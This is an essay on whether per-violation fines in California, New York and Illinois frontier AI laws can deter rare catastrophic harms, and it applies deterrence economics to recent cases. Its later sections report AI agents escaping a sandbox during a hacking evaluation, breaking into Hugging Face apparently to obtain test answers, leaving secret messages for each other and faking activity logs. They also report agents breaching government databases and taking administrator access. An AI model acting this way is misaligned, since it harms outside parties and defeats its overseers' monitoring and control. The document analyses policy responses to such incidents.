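# Can per-violation fines deter low-probability catastrophic harms from AI developers?

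## How a penalty is meant to prevent rare, large harms

Laws in California, New York and Illinois regulate companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. They apply to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Lawmakers were concerned about catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon. The usual sanction is a civil fine for each violation, with a maximum between $1 million and $3 million, while the catastrophes could cost billions of dollars or more.

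A fine can deter even when it is much smaller than the harm it is meant to prevent. The fine for parking in front of a fire hydrant is tiny compared with the cost of a house burning down, yet most drivers leave hydrants clear. The fine's effect depends on whether the driver owes it for parking there or only if there is a fire, how often someone notices the car, and how much the driver wants the space. Economists have developed these ideas into a small body of theory that explains fairly precisely when a modest penalty can work.

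### Fines, odds and the size of the harm

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) analyzes lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice, in which a person commits an offense when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and money would bring elsewhere. Becker used "crime" broadly enough to include tax evasion and traffic violations, so the analysis extends easily to a company deciding whether to follow a safety rule.

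A fine's deterrent effect depends on its size and the chance of having to pay it. For an offender who is neutral toward risk, meaning one who cares only about the average outcome, only the product of the two matters. A $1 million fine with a one-in-four chance of payment deters as much as a $250,000 fine that is certain to be paid. Becker noticed that this seems to make enforcement cheap. Police and courts cost money, whereas a larger fine only moves more money from the offender to the public, so a government could catch very few offenders, fine them enormously and get the same deterrence. Becker suggested some reasons why this might fail, including that judges and juries may be reluctant to convict when the punishment is very severe. A more obvious obstacle is that offenders may not have enough money to pay the fine.

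Becker's analysis gives two answers to how large a fine should be. If some offenses benefit the offender more than they harm everyone else, the fine should equal the harm plus the cost of catching the offender, so that people offend only when their gain exceeds that total. If the harm always exceeds the gain, the ideal number of offenses is zero, and any fine larger than the gain will achieve that, provided the authorities always catch the offender. Becker traces this second rule to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. A shortcut that might lead to a catastrophe can cause thousands of times more harm than the developer gains from it, so the size of the fine depends heavily on which rule applies.

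A penalty equal to the harm is too low if the company sometimes escapes liability. If the harm is H and the company is held liable with probability q, it pays only q × H on average. Charging H/q when it is held liable raises the average payment to H. In an example from Justia's *The Costs and Benefits of Tort Liability*, defective bolts go unrecognized as the cause in four out of five accidents, so manufacturers will do too little about defects unless they expect to pay five times the damage in the fifth. American courts can award a multiple of this sort as punitive damages, within limits that were at issue in the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill litigation.

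Bentham wrote that "the more deficient in certainty a punishment is, the severer it should be". Becker points out that this is correct only when the government can't control the chance of conviction. A government that can choose both the chance of conviction and the severity of punishment will often want to raise them together as offenses become more serious.

### A running example

In a hypothetical case, a developer can spend $20 million a year on a precaution, such as more thorough testing before each release, that cuts the yearly chance of a $50 billion harm from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000. The expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) drops from $100 million a year to $50 million. The precaution prevents $50 million a year in expected harm and costs $20 million, so the developer ought to take it.

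A developer that is certain to pay the whole $50 billion will take the precaution without prompting from a regulator, since it now keeps the $50 million saving. Economists say that it has internalized the risk. Uncertain liability weakens the incentive. With a 50% chance of having to pay, the precaution still saves the company $25 million a year, more than the $20 million it costs. Below 40%, the saving is less than the cost, and the company skips the precaution unless the court raises the award. At 25%, the award under the H/q rule is $200 billion.

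### When the company cannot pay

Hardly any company could pay $200 billion, and many could not cover $50 billion. A company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. J. S. Summers analyzed the economics of this problem in "The Case of the Disappearing Defendant" (1983), and Steven Shavell treated it more generally in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Shavell observes that a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000. By the same logic, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because others would bear most of those losses.

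Written as a formula, the company chooses its spending on care, x, to minimize

x + p(x) · min(F, A)

where p(x) is the chance of an accident, F is the sum the company would owe and A is its assets. The expression min(F, A) means whichever of the two is smaller. Extra care lowers p(x), but each additional dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before, so the company keeps spending until one more dollar of care saves just one dollar in expected payments.

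So long as A is larger than F, the wealth of the company makes no difference, and if F equals the harm then the company spends the right amount. Once A is below F, avoiding an accident saves the company only A. Each bit of safety is now worth less to it while costing as much as before, and so it stops spending sooner. Shavell proves that care keeps falling as assets shrink, and that a company with little enough to lose takes no care at all. Raising F does not help, because F has dropped out of the calculation. (Shavell mentions a wrinkle that Summers overlooked: money spent on care is no longer there to lose. For rare accidents the effect is tiny. A $10 billion company in the running example would save about $20,000 a year this way.)

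The precaution in the example removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster each year, so its yearly value to the developer is a thousandth of what the developer would lose in a disaster.

| Most the developer can lose | Yearly value of the precaution to the developer | Does it spend the $20 million? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1,000 | No |
| $10 billion | $10 million | No |
| $20 billion | $20 million | Indifferent |
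| $50 billion | $50 million | Yes |

A developer that can lose only $10 billion declines the precaution because it costs $20 million a year and reduces the developer's expected losses by only $10 million. That decision leaves society $30 million a year worse off. The developer breaks even on the precaution if it has $20 billion to lose. As the top row shows, a $1 million fine owed only after a catastrophe creates a deterrent of just $1,000 a year. A company worth several hundred billion dollars has more than enough at stake to justify the precaution, but it would still be judgment-proof against a harm in the trillions.

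A company that cannot pay poses a different problem from one that is never caught. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, note that earlier writers used the terms for the two interchangeably, and they propose to keep them apart. They are right to, because the H/q rule solves only the second problem. A larger award can make up for the defendants who escape liability, but it adds no deterrence for a defendant that would already lose everything it has. If the $10 billion developer also has an even chance of escaping liability, the precaution is worth $5 million a year to it, however large the award.

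The incentive to take care also depends on the legal standard. The calculations so far assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any accident it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court considers proper. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, notes that the incentives under these rules diverge when the defendant is judgment-proof, and Shavell's earlier analysis found that negligence better preserves the incentive to take care. If a court would treat the $20 million precaution as proper care, taking it removes the developer's entire 1-in-500 chance of losing its assets, whereas under strict liability it removes only half. The break-even stake therefore falls from $20 billion to $10 billion. But negligence requires the court to know more, which is difficult with a new technology. Under strict liability, a court only has to measure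 the harm, as Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents*, whereas under negligence it must also determine how much care was proper and how much the company took.

A judgment-proof company also won't reliably fix the problem by insuring itself. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium pays for losses that the victims would otherwise have borne. Shavell shows that a risk-neutral party in this position buys no insurance.

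Shavell's 1986 article describes several other ways governments can intervene, all with drawbacks. Compulsory insurance works well if the insurer can observe how careful the company is and adjust the premium. If the insurer can't, a fully covered company may take even less care than one that risks its own assets. Requiring a minimum level of assets excludes the poorest operators, but also some who would willingly pay for the risk they create. In Shavell's example, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage, but its expected harm is only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an operator willing and able to pay the $100,000. The government can also hold parent companies liable, threaten managers with prison, or tell the company directly what precautions to take.

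### Fines for the act instead of the harm

Damages are a harm-based penalty, which a company owes only when harm occurs. A company owes an act-based penalty for breaking a rule, whether or not harm follows. A speeding ticket is act-based, and so is a per-violation fine for a developer that skips a required safety test. Someone has to look for these breaches, because there may be no victim to report them. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) lists regulators, inspectors, tax auditors, police and prosecutors among those who do this.

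The standard argument for controlling acts directly comes from two papers that Shavell circulated in 1983 and published in 1984. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) lists four considerations: whether the government or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. The case for regulation is stronger when the company could not pay or would escape a lawsuit. Shavell concludes that liability should be the main control on ordinary accidents, but that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment also need direct constraints.

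Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, analyzes the trade-off using the same formula as before, except that the chance of a lawsuit now multiplies the smaller of harm and assets. The regulator in this model cannot tell a dangerous company from a fairly safe one, so it sets a single standard suited to the average. As a result, the safer companies spend too much on care and the more dangerous ones spend too little. Liability avoids this problem because each company knows its own risks and responds to them. Regulation works better when companies have few assets, when victims seldom sue, or when the companies are much alike. In intermediate cases, using both works best. The standard can then be somewhat lower than regulation alone would need, because the prospect of liability leads the more dangerous companies to take more care than the standard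 requires. But if assets or the odds of a lawsuit are low enough, liability adds nothing to the standard.

Frontier AI is a hard case for this model. Catastrophic harms could exceed what developers can pay, which favors regulation, but developers probably know much more about their own systems than any regulator does, which favors liability.

Shavell's model assumes that companies meet the standard. Real companies need a reason to, so Becker's point about the gain applies here. Skipping the precaution saves the developer $20 million a year. If the law requires the precaution, any expected fine above $20 million a year makes skipping it unprofitable, and this calculation doesn't depend on the $50 billion. The $10 billion developer can easily pay a fine of that size, and the fine can come due in any year the developer breaks the rule, instead of once in several centuries. This is a good argument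 for modest fines, and the strongest one.

At $1 million per violation, the authorities must count at least 20 violations a year to cancel the $20 million a developer saves by skipping the precaution, even if they are certain to detect the breach. If they have a 50% chance of detecting it, they must count 40. These figures assume the fine is the developer's only incentive to take the precaution. A developer that also stands to lose $10 billion in an accident already values the precaution at $10 million, so the fine only has to offset the other $10 million, and the counts fall to 10 and 20.

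The fine's deterrent effect depends on the unit of violation, which is what the law counts as one breach. If a year without testing is one violation, the developer pays at most $1 million and saves $20 million. If each day without testing is a violation, the maximum fine is $365 million, and skipping the tests no longer makes financial sense.

Act-based fines also have weaknesses. Someone has to write the rule, and a fine for skipping a test does not address a danger that nobody thought to test for. Liability covers harm from any source. In a paper comparing liability with corrective taxes, Shavell notes that liability can work without the state estimating the expected harm, as long as injurers pay for the harm that occurs. A fine larger than the gain from a violation also enforces a bad rule as effectively as a good one. If the precaution had cost $80 million a year for the same $50 million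 reduction in expected harm, a fine large enough to compel it would have wasted $30 million a year.

Fines for violations also don't cover the risk that remains when developers comply. Even with the precaution in place, the developer in the example creates $50 million of expected harm a year, and it pays no fine for that harm if it obeys the rules. Shavell makes the same criticism of safety regulation in general, which can make companies more careful but leaves them too willing to engage in the risky activity at all. A developer could follow every testing rule and still release a model whose expected harm exceeds its profits.

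### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The example treats the probabilities as known. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier ones, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so a figure like 1 in 500 would be a guess. This is a bigger problem for harm-based penalties, because their deterrent effect depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. A developer that thinks the danger is a tenth of its true size will value the precaution at $5 million a year, and will turn it down even if it would have to pay the full $50 billion after a catastrophe. In an extension of the liability-and-regulation model, Shavell finds that such underestimates widen the gap between actual and ideal care, and that a better-informed regulator can correct for them. An act-based fine works even on a developer that considers catastrophe impossible, but the legislature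 still needs some estimate of the risk to know whether the rule is worth having.

The company in these models also cares only about profit. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that frontier AI developers face other pressures, including a race for market share that they see as existential and the overconfidence common in young industries with many venture-backed startups. Safety research also benefits competitors who did not pay for it. These pressures mostly push developers toward too little care. A race can also make act-based fines too small, because it raises the gain from breaking the rule. If skipping the tests gets a model to market a month early, the developer gains whatever that month is worth on top of the $20 million. If the total gain is $200 million, the authorities would have to count 200 violations a year instead of 20. Some developers may care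 about safety for its own sake, which would help, but it would make little sense to design a penalty around them.

Finally, the calculation assumes that money can measure the harm. Courts already put rough figures on death and pain. But for the worst outcomes people fear from AI, such as a pandemic that kills a large part of humanity, H has no sensible dollar value, and there might be no functioning court to collect the penalty. Harm-based penalties are useless in those cases, however rich the company. A fine for the act can still be calculated, since it depends on what the developer saves by breaking the rule, but nobody can justify the rule itself by comparing $20 million of cost with $50 million of benefit.

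## What frontier AI laws charge for a violation

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026, so that it now closely resembles SB 53. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, though developers' main duties under the Illinois law begin a year later.

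All three laws rely mainly on disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. It must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The narrow definition of that term became very important in the summer of 2026.

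### The breaches that carry a fine

The text of SB 53, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, makes a large frontier developer liable for a civil penalty if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish a required document, or to send it to the state
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework
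- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own framework

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty. A false statement doesn't count as a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

New York's clause covers the same four breaches and caps the fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, 2026). Illinois sets the same caps. It also requires an annual audit by an independent third party, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists skipping the audit among the breaches that carry a fine.

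| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

SB 53 penalizes developers for failing to publish required documents, making false statements, violating their own frameworks or failing to report incidents on time, but not for causing a catastrophe. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If a model helped someone release a pathogen that killed 10,000 people, a developer that had met all these requirements would owe nothing under SB 53. If its only violation was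 failing to report the incident on time, it would owe at most $1 million. Victims could still sue under ordinary law, because SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place.

These are therefore purely act-based penalties. That is not a defect in itself, but most of the rules here concern what a developer tells people. Only the duty to follow the framework governs what the developer does to make its models safe, and the developer writes the framework. The law requires the framework to address ten topics, such as how the company sets risk thresholds and how it secures its models against theft, but sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a company that promises little can comply at little expense.

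A developer can also revise its promises under SB 53, as long as it publishes any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites an index in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. SB 53 does not penalize such a retreat if the company publishes it properly.

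Another, smaller gap is that the penalty clause does not cover developers that train frontier models but earn less than $500 million a year. These developers must also report incidents and publish a shorter report on each model.

### How the sums fell

SB 53 was Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law. Newsom had vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024, while insisting that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". A July 2025 draft of SB 53 left the size of the penalty blank. Lawmakers then set a maximum of $10 million, with tiers that rose with the gravity of the violation. In early September, shortly before the final votes, they cut the maximum to $1 million and removed the tiers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) attributes the changes to "opposition concerns" and calls the result "much more lenient"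 than SB 1047. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also reports that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

The same amendments removed a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030. In one week, the legislature reduced both the fine and the chance that a violator would have to pay it.

In a joint letter that the committee reprinted, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still called $1 million "excessive" for "a possible paperwork error". They wanted the law to cover only material failures and to give companies at least 60 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported similar complaints, mostly made privately to Wiener's office, about needless filings, trade secrets and a patchwork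 of state laws.

The paperwork objection is weaker than it sounds, because the penalty depends on severity and a court can impose a small fine for a small mistake. A company that files a report a day late might pay $5,000 under either version, so lowering the ceiling helps only companies whose conduct deserved a fine above the new ceiling, such as $8 million. The objection is a good argument for the tiers, which the legislature dropped.

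Supporters of the final bill mostly defended it as a way to make developers disclose information, not for the size of its fine. Anthropic wrote to the committee that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. It warned that without the law, companies could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes the law as "preventive, not punitive", since it tries to reduce risks in advance and puts less weight on liability. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), however, quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

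New York's fines started higher and fell by the same proportion. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million as a condition of signing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* cites reports that she would have preferred a flat $1 million. The clearest argument for the change is consistency between states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that companies can more easily comply in several states at once when the laws are similar.

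The negotiations may have weakened New York's law more by removing a deployment ban than by lowering the fines. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the original RAISE Act prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". That rule applied to the decision to deploy, whatever the developer had promised in its own documents. New York's current penalty clause contains no similar rule.

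### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning that it might help someone do significant damage by hacking. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required special safeguards against such a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

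OpenAI disputed this, arguing that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

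It's hard to say who was right without knowing how a court would read the framework, which is a weakness in the law. SB 53 turns a document that a company wrote for its own purposes into a binding rule, so every loose phrase in it becomes a possible defense. The good-faith exception applies only to false statements, so OpenAI could not use it against a charge of failing to follow its framework. But the attorney general would still have to prove what the framework required, as well as a technical claim about the model's autonomy, using evidence that mostly belongs to OpenAI. Companies are safest writing vague frameworks if courts give them the benefit of the doubt, and clear frameworks that promise very little if courts read ambiguities against them.

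Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. The embarrassment may well have been a larger penalty than a fine, since OpenAI could have owed at most $1 million if the release counted as one violation.

### The Hugging Face attack

An incident in July 2026 tested the reporting duty. OpenAI was evaluating internally how well its models could hack and had switched off the safety filters that normally block such behavior. The models ran in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet. They found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to get the answers to the evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

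At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The office later said that the law was not supposed to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Mission Local reported both statements.

SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compare the attack with them. Three require somebody to have suffered serious harm:

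- **Access to model weights.** The weights are the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Stealing, altering or gaining unauthorized access to them counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Nobody was physically hurt in the Hugging Face attack.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The conduct fits this category fairly well, since it covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But the harm has to flow from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds. The damage to Hugging Face was nowhere near that.
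- **Loss of control.** OpenAI clearly lost control of its models, but this category also requires death or bodily injury.

Developers must also report a model that uses deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is harmed. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

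In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have been deceptive, though the models might also have simply used every available means to solve the task. The public evidence did not yet show whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In August, an outside investigation led by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. These actions look a lot like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring.

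The exception for evaluations probably doesn't settle the matter either. KQED reported that SB 53 excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill inside a sandbox.

The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena considered the attack too remote from the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute, because it caused little financial damage and no injuries. One could reasonably reply that hundreds of agents cooperating to break into an outside company, and falsifying records as they went, is some evidence of how likely a worse attack is. Snow's conclusion is defensible, but the opposite one probably is too. Arnold and Llerena's broader complaint is more persuasive. A developer often can't know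 whether an incident shows increased risk until someone has investigated it, and the purpose of a report is to prompt that investigation.

The attack would very likely have qualified under an earlier draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in July 2025. That draft covered any loss of control that caused damage to "rights in money or property", with no minimum amount, and it covered deception even when catastrophic risk did not increase. Lawmakers narrowed the definition the same summer they settled the fine. The narrowing probably weakened the reporting duty more than the choice of fine did, because a developer can't be fined for failing to report an incident that the definition excludes. New York and Illinois copied the narrow definition.

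Even if the attack had been reportable, SB 53 would have required a report containing only the date, the reasons the incident qualified, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. OpenAI had already told the public more than that. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the attack, according to Mission Local.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

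On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had supported only after Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face attack almost exactly. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development, but neither change would raise the fine.

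In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, said the requirements OpenAI requested could become a "moat" that protects established companies from competitors who can't afford the staff and monitoring technology. He also thought the safeguards might be necessary, and saw no contradiction between the two views. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Newsom about burdening smaller companies with compliance costs that large ones could absorb.

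The legislature does not appear to have acted on OpenAI's request, which came only days before the session ended. Nair (2026) lists four AI bills, all endorsed by OpenAI, that were awaiting Newsom's decision on September 9. They dealt with independent risk assessments, standards for AI auditors, child safety and biological threats, and none seems to have changed SB 53's definition of an incident. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reported that legislators were still questioning AI executives and calling for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards in late October. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

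### Ceilings that grow with the company or the model

A fixed fine matters less to a company as it grows. The European Union's AI Act avoids this by tying its maximum fine to revenue. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act as adopted in 2024 gave the Commission this power from August 2, 2026, a year after the providers' duties began to apply. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $150 million, which is 150 times California's maximum for one violation.

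Article 101 also lets the Commission fine a company that refuses to provide documents or access to a model for evaluation. California's law, SB 53, has no equivalent. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that it provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", so the attorney general has to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. At least on paper, the right to inspect therefore makes large European fines a much stronger deterrent than the difference in maximum fines suggests. But the Commission has to keep its fines proportionate, and it may rarely impose one near the maximum.

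SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first offense at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for a repeat offense at 30%. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the caps would have started at roughly $10 million and $30 million, the same sums as in the first version of the RAISE Act. For a $1 billion training run, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million.

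Basing the maximum fine on a model's computing cost instead of the company's revenue has some merit. A conglomerate would not face a larger fine merely because it sells a lot of advertising, and a startup with an expensive model and few customers could still face a large one. But computing cost is a poor guide to harm. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models for less, which would lower the maximum fine without making the models safer.

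The bigger problem with SB 1047's penalty was its trigger. According to the Assembly committee, a developer would have owed the penalty if its model caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. A $100 million penalty that comes due only after a disaster would make the precaution in the running example worth $100,000 a year to the developer. A $1 million fine that the developer is certain to pay for skipping the precaution deters ten times as much. SB 1047's percentages alone would have done very little about rare catastrophes, but the bill also covered imminent risks before any harm occurred and would have allowed the attorney general to seek damages, including punitive damages.

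### Are the duties cheap enough for a small fine?

The best defense of the $1 million ceiling is that SB 53 is a disclosure law, and disclosure costs developers little. If a developer saves only $200,000 by not writing a report, a $1 million fine is ample. Ziosi likewise describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for future policies.

A $1 million fine can deter a developer from withholding a required document, because producing the document should cost less. If an employee who can write a framework or a model report costs $500,000 a year, $1 million pays for two of them full time. The extra work should take less than that, since developers were already publishing similar documents voluntarily. Violations are also easy to detect, because anyone can see that a document is missing from a company's website. A developer that released four models in a year and published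 nothing would miss one framework, four model reports and about four quarterly summaries for the state. If a court treated each as a separate violation of the worst kind, the fines would total $9 million in California and, once its law takes effect, $25 million in New York.

The defense is weaker for incident reports and honest statements. Filing a report costs almost nothing, but it can alert the attorney general to a wider failure and lead to an investigation, a lawsuit or pressure to stop work on a valuable model. California reduces this risk by exempting the reports from its public records law and publishing only anonymous summaries. Still, a company with an alarming incident to hide could easily have more than $1 million at stake, and its chance of being caught may be low. At a hearing on the Hugging Face attack, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said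 it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The defense fails for the duty to follow the framework. A company that promises to test a model for dangerous abilities, or to secure it against theft, has to do the work as well as describe it. OpenAI said that its improved safeguards for training and evaluation required "substantial engineering work" and a meaningful amount of computing power, and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no dollar figure, but a company of its size would not describe a cost below $1 million that way.

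Delaying a release may matter more than the engineering work. Suppose a developer can release a model one month early by breaking a promise in its framework, the new model raises revenue by 5%, and a quarter of the extra revenue is profit. These numbers are illustrative and ignore any lasting advantage from reaching customers first.

| Annual revenue | Time taken to earn $1 million in revenue | Profit from releasing a month early | Maximum EU fine |
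|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 17.5 hours | $0.5 million | €15 million |
| $5 billion | 1 hour 45 minutes | $5 million | $150 million |
| $50 billion | 10.5 minutes | $52 million | $1.5 billion |

A $1 million fine, if it is certain to be imposed, is enough to deter a company that only just qualifies as a large frontier developer. But a $5 billion company, ten times larger, gains five times the fine by breaking its promise, and a $50 billion company gains more than fifty times the fine. If New York and Illinois also sued over the same release, the maximum combined fine would be $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a repeat. That would deter the $5 billion company only from a repeat violation, and it would not deter the $50 billion company in either case. The European maximum fine would be high enough to deter all three companies even if only one violation in 25 led to it.

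A developer has other reasons to keep its promises. Customers and employees may object if it doesn't, and a plaintiff could later use a broken safety commitment as evidence of negligence. But the competition Anthropic warns about increases what a developer gains by breaking a promise, while the fine stays at $1 million.

Illinois's audit requirement could do more to deter violations than its larger fine. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an audit. The auditor must explain each way the developer departed from the law, and the developer must send the report to the attorney general and publish a redacted copy. If the audit raised the chance of a fine from 10% to 80%, the expected fine for a repeat violation would rise from $300,000 to $2.4 million. Without the audit, Illinois would have needed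 a maximum fine of $24 million to get the same effect.

What counts as a single violation could matter even more, and neither California's penalty clause nor New York's defines it. New York's RAISE Act does set a daily fine for one minor breach, operating without a current disclosure statement on file, but the fine is $1,000 a day.

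## California v. OpenAI and how violations are counted

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. He relies on a consumer protection law that caps fines at $2,500 per violation, one four-hundredth of SB 53's maximum. The consumer protection law doesn't define a violation either. Depending on how the court counts violations, OpenAI's maximum fine could be a few thousand dollars or many billions.

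### What Bonta alleges

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

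Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents broke into foreign government databases holding health information and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

That number comes from OpenAI, and Bonta suspects there were more incidents. His office served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He now accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Arnold and Llerena argued in July that authorities would need investigative powers to learn the details of such incidents, but if Bonta is right, even those powers have not been enough.

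The complaint's caption names two legal bases, the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and public nuisance. The UCL prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance is, roughly, something that harms or obstructs a whole community, and California's Civil Code lets public officials act to stop one. *Vinyas's Shortform*, a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, lists the conduct Bonta objects to under each (Vinyas, 2026). The UCL claims cover misleading public statements about safety, the agents' use of impersonation and stolen credentials, and the development of highly capable models without matching safeguards. The nuisance claims cover the break-ins themselves and the continuing risk to anyone in California with an internet-connected device.

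Bonta wants an injunction against these practices, an order to fix the nuisance, repayment of money gained through unfair competition, surrender of the profits, legal fees, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The two named defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group PBC, so a court could double any penalty total.

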